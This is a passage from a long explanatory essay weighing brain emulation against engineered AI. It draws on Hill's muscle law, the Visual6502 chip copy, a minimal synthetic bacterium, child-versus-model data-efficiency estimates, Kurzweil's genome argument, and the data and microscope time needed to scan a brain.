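Byrnes makes the theoretical case for this plan in an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He begins with the idea that evolution can produce simple behaviour by extremely complicated means. In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit did its task partly through electrical side effects that no engineer would have used, and it worked differently on supposedly identical chips.

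Byrnes's biological example is the group of about 30 neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for years and still can't fully explain how it works, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes but didn't check. Its function is easy to describe, though. It produces a rhythm, which a programmer can write in one line of code. Sandberg and Bostrom used the lobster's version of this circuit as an example of successful modelling. The two accounts are compatible, since a detailed model can reproduce a rhythm before anyone can fully explain it.

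From cases like these, Byrnes concludes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same thing. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform system for learning patterns, predicting and choosing actions. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, because an instinct there may have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, leaving no simple explanation for its exact form. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than a full account of a worm's 100 neurons, because "intelligence" refers to particular abilities that researchers can look for, while any detail of the worm might be an adaptation or an accident.

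Byrnes presents much of this as intuition, and it may not follow that something useful is possible to write down. A trained neural network is useful, yet engineers usually can't write an equivalent program by hand. Byrnes could answer that they did write the training program, which is short and clear. His claim is therefore stronger if intelligence comes mostly from a simple learning rule than if much of it depends on structure that evolution built up piece by piece.

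A reader commenting on Byrnes's 2023 essay also proposed a way to reproduce function without understanding it. Researchers would film mice in a laboratory full of sensors and train a neural network to control a virtual mouse that behaves the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's weights from brain scans. The result would be a simulation of the mouse rather than an emulation. Byrnes had already objected to a similar plan for people. He argued that recordings of brain activity can't reveal a memory the person never recalled during the recording, and that video is far cheaper to collect than brain data for anyone who only wants AGI.

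### Hill's law of muscle

Muscle is a useful comparison because scientists found a good description of what it does before they knew how it works. In 1938 the British physiologist A. V. Hill published an equation relating how hard a muscle pulls to how fast it shortens:

(F + a)(v + b) = (F₀ + a)b

F is the force, v is the speed of shortening, and F₀ is the force when the muscle pulls as hard as it can without shortening. The constants a and b come from fitting the equation to a particular muscle. Hill stimulated frog muscles electrically until they contracted fully, let them shorten against different loads, and measured how fast they shortened and how much heat they gave off.

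With no load (F = 0), the muscle reaches its top speed, vmax = bF₀/a, so a/F₀ = b/vmax. *Active Force Generation in Cardiac Muscle Cells* gives Hill's value for this ratio as 0.22. For a muscle 38 millimetres long, his constants imply a top speed of about 4.7 centimetres a second.

Suppose that the fraction is 0.25, so that a = 0.25F₀ and b = 0.25vmax, and that the muscle shortens at 30% of its top speed. Then:

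F = (F₀ + a)b/(v + b) − a
= (1.25F₀ × 0.25vmax)/(0.55vmax) − 0.25F₀
≈ 0.32F₀

Power is force times speed, which gives 0.318F₀ × 0.3vmax, or about 0.095F₀vmax. The same calculation at other speeds gives the whole curve:

| Speed (fraction of vmax) | Force (fraction of F₀) | Power (fraction of F₀vmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.071 |
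| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With these constants, power peaks at 31% of top speed, so the worked example is almost at the maximum. This muscle produces the most power when its load is slightly under a third of the greatest force it can exert. The calculation uses two measured constants and requires no knowledge of what is inside the muscle.

Hill didn't know the mechanism. In the 1920s he had thought of muscle as a kind of stretched, sticky material, and other researchers thought that long protein chains folded up to shorten it. The modern account dates from 1954, when Andrew Huxley and the unrelated Hugh Huxley each co-wrote a paper proposing that two sets of protein filaments slide past each other. In 1957 Andrew Huxley added a mathematical model in which small projections called cross-bridges repeatedly attach to the neighbouring filament, pull and let go. He chose the rates of attachment and detachment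 so that the model reproduced Hill's curve, as Herzog, Powers and colleagues describe in *A new paradigm for muscle contraction* (2015). The description of function came 16 years before the sliding-filament proposal, and the first detailed model of the mechanism had to match it.

Physiologists also kept using Hill's force–velocity curve after his explanation of it proved wrong. He thought the constant a in his equation represented the extra heat a muscle gives off per unit of shortening. *Molecular Events of the Crossbridge Cycle Reflected in the Force–Velocity Relationship* notes that later measurements showed this heat changing with speed and load, so it could not equal a constant. The same article explains that the curve comes from many cross-bridges working out of step with one another, so a researcher who studied only one would not have found it.

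In their review *On the Shape of the Force-Velocity Relationship in Skeletal Muscles* (2019), Alcazar, Csapo and colleagues report that muscles depart from Hill's equation near their greatest force and near their top speed. The equation's constants vary with temperature and species, and it fails when a muscle is stretched while pulling. Huxley's 1957 model also fails in that case, predicting far too much force. Herzog and colleagues think a third protein, titin, accounts for part of what happens during stretching. Physiologists are still revising the mechanism, but *Numerical instability of Hill-type muscle models* describes modern models of muscle mechanics as based on Hill's equation.

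How much of this detail a designer needs depends on the task. To design a robot's leg, an engineer has to know the force, speed and power required at each joint, the energy available and the weight the robot can carry. The engineer can ignore filaments, blood supply, growth and repair, and also Hill's curve, because an electric motor has its own force-speed curve. Someone modelling an athlete's jump needs Hill's curve but usually not the filaments. A doctor studying an inherited muscle disease may need to know about the proteins.

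### Walking machines

Models of walking can be even simpler. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* uses a model in which all of a person's weight sits at one point on top of a stiff leg. The body swings over the foot in an arc, like an upside-down pendulum, and this part of the step needs no added energy. Energy is needed at the end of the arc, when the body is moving forward and down and has to start moving forward and up. A push from the back leg just before the front foot lands uses the least energy to make this change. The model uses these few assumptions to predict how the work of walking should grow with step length and width.

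The model leaves out a good deal. According to *Biomechanical models in the lower-limb exoskeletons development*, it doesn't reproduce the two peaks of force that a real foot exerts on the ground during each step. It still helps explain why walkers need little active control to avoid falling forwards or backwards but must keep correcting their balance from side to side. Engineers have also used such models to plan the steps of two-legged robots.

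Passive walking machines take the idea to an extreme. They have swinging legs but no motors or computer, and they walk down a gentle slope because gravity replaces the energy lost at each step. Engineers added small motors to this design to make robots that walk on level ground. One is Cornell Ranger, which *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* calls the world's most economical two-legged robot. Excluding its control electronics, it uses about 0.11 units of energy to move each unit of weight one unit of distance, compared with about 0.41 for a person walking slowly.

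Ranger walks more slowly than a person, at 0.6 metres a second against 1.0, and its gait takes more mechanical work, 0.08 units against 0.05. It still uses less energy overall, mostly because its motors waste less than muscles do and it has fewer other uses for energy. This supports Yudkowsky's argument well, since Ranger's designers used the principle behind human walking but replaced the muscles with something more efficient. But Ranger does only one part of what legs do, and the pendulum model leaves out abilities that runners and climbers use.

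### Where the analogy breaks down

Hill could measure everything his equation describes with a lever, a clock and a heat sensor. Researchers also agreed on what muscle is for, as they did with the pancreas in Kurzweil's example. A brain's outputs can't be listed as briefly as those of a muscle or a pancreas. Two people can react differently to the same question because of something that happened to one of them 20 years ago, and no curve relating question to answer would capture this.

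Muscle has a very limited memory. A muscle that has just been stretched while active exerts more force than one that contracted at the same length without being stretched, and Herzog and colleagues show that the standard theory can't predict this. Most designers can treat the effect as a small correction. But a brain's present behaviour depends on everything the person has learned, so a functional description that left out the effects of past events would miss most of what makes the brain useful.

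Byrnes would answer that AGI requires a description only of the abilities called intelligence, not of everything a brain does, and that the learning rule might be simple even if what people learn is not. Part of the analogy then holds, because a designer could look for the brain's equivalent of Hill's law in how the neocortex learns and ignore hunger, breathing and one person's memories. Whether such a law exists is an empirical question that studying muscle can't answer.

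The history of motors raises a different problem for the function-first view. Engineers had steam engines and electric motors long before 1938, and they didn't develop them by studying muscle. They needed to understand some physics and the job, which was to move loads. If intelligence is like muscle in this respect, engineers could build AGI from a clear idea of the task without learning how the brain performs it. The analogy would then be a reason not to copy the brain, but not much of a reason to study it first.

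### A microprocessor copied from photographs

In 2007 Yudkowsky also challenged advocates of copying to name one case in which people had reverse-engineered a system by duplicating its elementary level without understanding how the higher levels worked. He then asked for a second case, and then whether either was important.

The best candidate is the MOS 6502, a 1975 microprocessor whose close relatives ran the Atari 2600 and the Commodore 64. By 2009 the original drawings were gone. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) explain in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* how their Visual6502 project rebuilt the circuit from photographs. They photographed the surface of a chip, stripped it down to the silicon and photographed it again. They then traced the outline of every component, about 20,000 of them, and used simple rules about which shapes touch to work out how the chip's 3,510 transistors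 connect. They made eight errors and caught each one while tracing. When they ran the circuit in a simulator that modelled only how transistors switch, it worked without any debugging. Together with a second chip copied in the same way, the simulated 6502 ran Atari games.

This is an emulation in the strict sense, accurate down to the individual transistor, yet nobody had to know which transistors add numbers and which store them.

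In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who both worked in neuroscience, then used the copy to test their field's methods. They had a complete wiring diagram and a perfect recording of every part, which no brain researcher has. They ran the chip as it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

They disabled each transistor in turn to see which games still ran, much as neurologists study people with damage to one area of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and a few seemed to be needed for only one. Such a transistor does some simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other games happened not to need at that point, so it would be a mistake to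 call it the *Donkey Kong* transistor.

They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the dot on the screen, the way neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. Some were strongly related to brightness, but they knew from the chip's design that none of these controlled it directly. Averaging the activity in each area produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but in the chip these were only a by-product of the computation. A statistical search for patterns across the whole chip found its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. No method revealed the organisation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit.

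The experiment clearly separates copying from understanding, because researchers could run the chip from its wiring diagram but could not explain it with these methods. It is weaker evidence about brains. Jonas and Kording admit that they applied the methods naively, that they studied only the first moments of three games, and that a processor differs from a brain in many ways. They think disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation.

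Other people did learn from the copy. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011) mentions a talk by the programmer Michael Steil, who used the recovered circuit to explain undocumented features of the chip. Steil already knew how processors work in general, so he knew what to look for. In this case the copy came before the understanding, the reverse of the order Yudkowsky predicted.

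Whether the 6502 meets his challenge depends on how strictly one reads it. The team built the copy without using any knowledge of the higher levels, but that knowledge existed. Engineers had designed the chip, its list of instructions was widely known, and the team had games whose correct behaviour anyone could recognise. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij warn that reverse engineering covers more than one method and proceeds differently for objects that people engineered.

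The team's next processor also shows how a copier can miss a necessary detail. Visual6502's *The ChipSim Simulator* explains that the team had to label transistors as weak or strong for the Motorola 6800, because that chip contained circuit arrangements they hadn't met before. A description without those labels had been enough for their previous chip, which was from the same period.

### A bacterium with unexplained genes

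Biology offers a second case, in a system no engineer designed. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes. They knew at most the general type of activity of 149 of them. They had started from a natural bacterium's genome and tested which genes it could lose. Early designs that relied more on existing knowledge of biology failed to produce a living cell. The researchers made the DNA chemically and put it into a cell of a related species. That cell's own machinery read the new genes, and the cell began to grow and divide.

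This meets the challenge better than the chip does, since no one knew what nearly a third of the genes did. But the researchers were copying a cell into another cell. They didn't have to describe what an unknown gene's protein does, because the cell made the protein and the protein then worked by ordinary chemistry. A programmer simulating the same bacterium would have to specify how all 149 of the unknown proteins behave. Someone emulating a brain is in the same position, and can include a molecule in the model only after finding out how it affects the signals.

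### When copying without understanding works

The two cases suggest what a copier needs in place of a theory of the whole:

| What the copier needs | 6502 chip | JCVI-syn3.0 | Human brain in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that behave correctly in the copy | One physical type of transistor, with a known rule | Real molecules, which need no model | Hundreds of types of neuron, many with unknown rules |
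| A record of everything that matters | Photographs of the chip's layers | A complete DNA sequence | Wiring, but little of the chemistry |
| A clear test of success | Known programs run | The cell grows and divides | Lifelike behaviour, with faults that are hard to locate |
| A way to handle change over time | Fixed wiring | The cell regulates itself | Plasticity rules, mostly unmeasured |

A brain copier who met all four of these conditions could succeed without a theory of intelligence, so the strongest function-first claim, that a copy can't work without one, is probably false. But none of the conditions is fully met for the human brain today, and knowledge of function is one of the few things that can make up for this. With it, researchers can work out which chemistry to measure and can test one region before the rest is ready.

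Better instruments could also fill these gaps. If someone found a way to measure every synapse's strength and plasticity in living tissue, the copier would need much less theory. For now, the most reasonable position therefore seems to be Koene's later one, that a copier has to understand a lot about how brains work in general but will need less of that understanding as measurements improve. On this view, Yudkowsky could still be right about the order of events, because researchers who know that much about brains may already know enough to build AGI some other way.

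## The case for engineered AI that learns from little data

Children learn to talk, reason and pick up new skills after hearing a tiny fraction of the words a language model is trained on. Some people who want to build AGI take this as proof that a much better way of learning exists. They think engineers can find it without scanning a brain, because engineers need only the procedure that turns experience into skill, not the wiring it produces in any one person. They also think an AI that learned this way wouldn't need to train on most of the internet. Kurzweil adds that the procedure must be fairly compact, because its inherited part has to fit into a person's genes.

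### How many words a child hears

The usual estimate, probably a generous one, is that a child has heard about 100 million words by age 13. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, cites recordings in which adults spoke a few million words a year around children under four. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard only tens of millions. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, posted in June 2026, assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by age 18.

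The largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dwarkesh Podcast puts the difference at close to a millionfold, which is the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times what the 18-year-old has heard and read, and the ratio reaches a million only at around 200 trillion. Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded to work on this problem, assumes that people take in more. Its figure is at most a few billion tokens by adulthood, according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*. That would still leave a gap of several thousandfold.

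Part of the gap exists because models learn a wider range of things than any person does. One model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, so it would need more text than a person even if it learned equally fast. Learning one new skill is a fairer comparison. Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. AI companies also pay hundreds of specialists to write examples for a single skill.

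*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that a trained model can learn quickly too. It can often use an unfamiliar piece of software correctly after reading the documentation once. But its weights don't change when it does this, so it loses what it learned once the text is no longer in its input. Models are slow to learn things permanently, whereas people can often pick something up from a few examples and retain it.

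### Training models on a child's budget

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on its first round, estimated that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more words than children do.

In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, teams trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and could go through them about ten times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The organisers supplied text that included speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles in simple English. They scored each model on language tasks and on how closely it resembled people, for instance in whether the words it predicted less well were the ones people read more slowly.

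In the 100-million-word track, no competition entry beat the previous year's winning design, which averaged 43.5 against 36.6 for the best new entry. In the 10-million-word track, the best entries beat the older design, 42.3 to 37.4. Many teams showed the model easy text before hard text, but the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training goal. Models that used more computing didn't reliably do better in these two tracks.

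The models learn grammar well. One test pairs a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect one and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Some of the 2025 models scored about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 round had also learned a wide variety of grammatical constructions, including difficult ones.

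These models do worse at understanding. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models fall short of people on a set of tasks that includes judging whether one statement follows from another. In one workshop paper, models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. The organisers considered testing models by prompting alone, with no extra training for each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from the prompt. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism for this kind of learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

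These results suggest that learning grammar takes much less text than learning to reason, at least with current methods. They also make it less likely that children learn quickly just because adults speak to them simply. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found no consistent advantage from speech to children. BabyLM's 2026 competition has a new multilingual track, evaluated mainly in English, Dutch and Chinese.

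BabyLM models are very small, though. The organisers' own had between 31 and 120 million parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of what a much larger model could learn from the same words. The NanoGPT Slowrun project trained larger models, with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, on 100 million tokens. sdpmas reports in *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* that, combined, they matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Much more computing produced this tenfold gain, towards closing a gap of at least several thousandfold.

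### Kurzweil's argument from the genome

At a conference in August 2010, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain looks, because the genome has to contain it. His calculation went as follows:

- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or "letters". Each is one of four, which takes two bits, so the total is 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes by his figure.
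- Much of the genome repeats itself. Compressing it without losing anything leaves about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

The press report of the talk gives no reason for assigning half to the brain, but assigning all of it would only double the answer.

The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It specifies molecular tools and some rules about when cells use them, and the brain then develops through interactions between cells that biologists barely understand. Myers's example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control cell growth by acting on larger groups of proteins, which researchers had to discover by experiment because they couldn't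 infer it from the sequence. AI can now predict the shape of most proteins, but knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to know everything it does in a living cell.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reconstruct a brain from the genome. He was setting an upper limit on how much information the brain's design could contain before the brain interacts with its environment. He added that the design is highly repetitive. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times.

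Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the size of a process's starting point doesn't limit the complexity of its result. Counting the transistors in a processor doesn't show how much code it runs. The neurologist Steven Novella argued in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

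Kurzweil's limit holds despite Myers's processor example, because programs reach a computer from outside, much as knowledge reaches a child. It also holds despite Novella's point if the aim is a system that learns, since engineers can give such a system experience too. Myers's stronger objection is about the cell. A short set of instructions is enough only if the machinery to carry them out already exists, and for the genome that machinery is a living cell full of working chemistry. The builders of the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 had such a cell, but a programmer doesn't, and must either describe the chemistry or find something simpler that does the same job. The figure of 25 million bytes therefore doesn't translate into a million lines of ordinary code.

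The limit does show that people can't inherit their wiring synapse by synapse. Twenty-five million bytes spread over 170 trillion synapses is about one bit for every 850,000 synapses, and even the uncompressed genome has only about one bit for every 28,000. General rules, chance and experience must determine the rest. This is good evidence that the inherited part of human learning is compact, and it favours looking for a learning method over copying the finished brain.

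But a compact method may be very hard to find. Thompson's evolved circuit had only 37 logic gates, and no engineer would have designed it. The genome also doesn't show how much computing the method needs to run.

### Whether evolution did the training

The genome's small size helps to answer a common objection, that comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair because the child starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that the largest models take up terabytes and the genome only 3 gigabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model's weights in it. That figure counts one byte for each letter of DNA, but two bits are enough, so the genome needs only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens the argument.

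Evolution could still have supplied something small and very valuable, such as the goals that guide learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that these goals matter most. Rewarding an AI program for reaching situations it hasn't seen before has helped it with games in which points are rare. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that curiosity may be simple enough to rediscover, but predicts that engineers would need a lot of computing to reproduce the drives that evolution tuned more finely. So the genome's size limits how much information evolution passed on, but not how much work it took to discover that information.

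Adults also have years of experience to draw on. In a 2018 experiment described in the same essay, Dubey and colleagues had people play an unfamiliar platform game, then disguised the parts players normally recognise, for example by replacing monsters and keys with plain blocks and hiding which surfaces would bear weight. When they hid the main visual cues together, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of these changes hardly affected a learning program on a similar game, since it hadn't been using such prior knowledge.

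The experiment suggests that people learn new games quickly mostly because they already know a lot about objects and goals, but it doesn't show how they came to know it. If they learned it as children, they did so from a few years of experience, which is also much less than an AI system would need.

Byrnes made this point about driving in a comment on the essay. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, but only after some 18 years of seeing, moving and reading, so Byrnes agrees that comparing those 30 hours with a self-driving company's data is unfair. He thinks a fair comparison still favours people, because no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The essay's author estimated a roughly 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well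 as a person from about two years of driving, which is still much more than 30 hours.

### What a child's senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things, and all of that is data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as a large language model is trained on. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15 million gigabytes, compared with 20,000 gigabytes of training text for the model.

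*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of these numbers. Measurements from guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% instead of doubling the total. Training datasets have also grown since 2024.

| By age 12 | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
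|---|---|---|
| Information per nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | About 10 bits a second |
| Total from both eyes | About 3,500 terabytes | About 300 terabytes |
| A model's training text | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes as stored, about 20 if compressed |
| Sight compared with text | About 170 times | About 4 to 15 times |

By this count, a 12-year-old has taken in somewhat more data than a language model. But much of the child's data is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. The corrected figures don't remove repetition over longer periods.

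Both Dwarkesh Podcast and Byrnes answer that people blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else. This is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on the volume of visual data. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that sight supplies more than 99% of the information reaching the brain. If so, a blind 12-year-old has taken in at most about 3 terabytes, which is less than the compressed text. Dwarkesh Podcast adds that deaf people who sign and read get by on far fewer than 200 million words, although signed language should count towards their total.

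The sensory objection is still partly right, because 3 terabytes is thousands of times more data than 100 million words of text. A blind child also learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a model that has only text must work it out from how people use the word. The millionfold figure therefore greatly overstates how much better the brain learns. Nobody knows by how much, since that depends on how much a child learns from each kind of experience.

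### Proposals for a faster learner

Better learning methods have contributed less to recent progress than better data, at least in small models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs published from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. By 2025, better text had cut the computing needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better designs had cut it 3.7-fold. The experiment measured savings in computing and used models far smaller than commercial ones, so it is only indirect evidence about data efficiency.

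An older proposal is for machines to learn by writing small programs that explain what they see. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a system that represented a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it, stroke by stroke. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the system picked out another example of it from 20 choices with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. Lake and other colleagues later argued that machines should learn causal models more generally, starting from basic ideas about objects, forces and people's goals.

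A reader of the LessWrong essay mentions a 2021 paper describing a system that used this approach to learn simple video games at close to human speed. In both cases the researchers supplied the right kind of program themselves. They built the 2015 system around the fact that people write in strokes, and the game player around objects and goals. These results support the claim that good starting assumptions reduce the data a system needs, but nobody has shown how to write down a set of assumptions that works for everything people learn.

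François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard the tasks are. By this definition, a program that plays perfect chess after millions of practice games may be very skilled without being very intelligent.

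Chollet also designed a test called ARC. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC's organisers have since released harder versions, including small games whose rules the player must discover.

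*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes the last two years of ARC results as a sign that well-trained models can learn a new pattern from about as few examples as people need. But an ARC score counts only the examples in each puzzle, while Chollet's definition also counts the experience a system had beforehand. OpenAI had trained o3 on an enormous amount of text and on published ARC puzzles. Its score shows that a model can become a fast learner after a great deal of training, but not that it can become one with little data.

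Another approach has the program learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, plays Atari games this way. It predicts what each move will lead to and reanalyses its old games as it improves. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 games. It did badly in games where points are rare and the player has to explore, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* compared with about 70,000 for people.

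Byrnes doubts that such results show human-like efficiency. A program that plays a hundred real games and millions of imagined ones has still practised millions of times. People also rehearse mentally, but they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while they do it, so they have no extra time for millions of repetitions.

### Saving data by using more computing

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has many more synapses than any current model is thought to have parameters. Dwarkesh Podcast uses a well-known formula to ask whether size alone could close the gap. It predicts a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

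L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants that researchers fitted to experiments, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computing optimally between N and D, the middle term is β/α, or 0.82, times the last term. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term. The last term could then grow 1.82-fold without making the predictions worse, which reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

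This limit applies to models trained with the most economical ratio of model size to text. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run, and the formula allows a bigger network to match these with less than a hundredth of the text. That saving is still far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap in words, so if words are the right comparison, a child must learn by a different method and not just with a bigger network.

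Other techniques get more out of the same text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. In another method, a model learns how related documents differ and then writes new ones for training. This recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of 20 times more original text. The essay predicts that most further gains will require extra computation for each example. A learner that needs little data might therefore need a lot of computation to train, and finding one wouldn't necessarily let anyone build AGI on a home computer.

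### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes is the clearest commercial bet on data efficiency. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it in late 2025 with Aidan Smith, who had worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink. It launched in January 2026 with $180 million. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) gives its valuation at launch as $1.5 billion. The lab treats the brain as "the floor, not the ceiling", meaning that the brain proves efficient learning is possible, but engineers may be able to do better. *Taking Flight*, an announcement by Index Ventures, one of the lab's investors, says the founders believe that models could become orders of magnitude more data-efficient.

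Flapping Airplanes plans to try many ideas, each of which will probably fail. Writing for Sequoia, another investor, Cahn explains in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that such research may take five to ten years, and that the lab prefers talented young people to well-known experts. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), Smith said he suspected that data-efficient models might be larger than today's, as the brain is, and no cheaper to run.

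In October 2026 the lab raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the lab had no product and had started writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector said getting even 10% more out of each chip would be extremely valuable. That may be true, but it would save computing rather than data. The higher valuation shows how much investors would pay for a better learning algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the lab has found one.

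## How much data and computing power each route needs

One of the main things engineered AI needs is a large amount of training text, but an AI that learned from as few words as a child hears would not need it. A brain copy needs no training text, because the original brain has already done the learning. It needs images of tissue sharp enough to show every synapse, and the images of one human brain would take up millions of times more storage than the text used to train the largest language models.

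### From images to wiring

A typical human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. To follow its thinnest fibres, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres on each side. A millimetre is 100,000 times that length, so:

voxels per cubic millimetre = (10⁵)³ = 10¹⁵
voxels in a brain = 1.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²¹

At two bytes per voxel, that is 2.4 zettabytes (1 zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes and cite an estimate that all the world's digital storage in 2025 could hold about 16. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would leave about 0.019 zettabytes. Using 25-nanometre voxels would cut the raw total about 16-fold, but the thinnest fibres would then be only two voxels wide.

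A scan that took a year would produce about 600 terabits of images a second. The detectors at CERN's particle collider produce more than ten times as much raw data, although filters discard most of it immediately. Moving the images would therefore be a big but not unprecedented engineering job.

The wiring diagram is much smaller than the images. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. A list could group synapses by sending neuron and record the receiving neuron for each one, along with a few bytes for the synapse's position, size and type. This would take 10 to 20 bytes per synapse, or 1.7 to 3.4 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. Tracing the neurons would reduce the data about a millionfold, to an amount an ordinary data centre can store. But the first people to scan a brain would probably want to keep the images too, since nobody knows yet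 which details a working copy needs.

### Electron microscopes

An electron microscope fires a beam of electrons at tissue stained with heavy metals such as osmium. The metals stick to cell membranes, so the electrons that bounce off or pass through form a greyscale picture of the cells' outlines. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring patches at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million over months of work because operators have to change samples and repair faults.

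At the higher average, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. That is 80 microscope-years, where one microscope-year is one machine running day and night for a year. The figure is a projection, since nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

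That figure is probably optimistic. According to the same survey, a five-year mouse scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. The survey also cites a 2023 estimate that a human scan would occupy 30,000 microscopes for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

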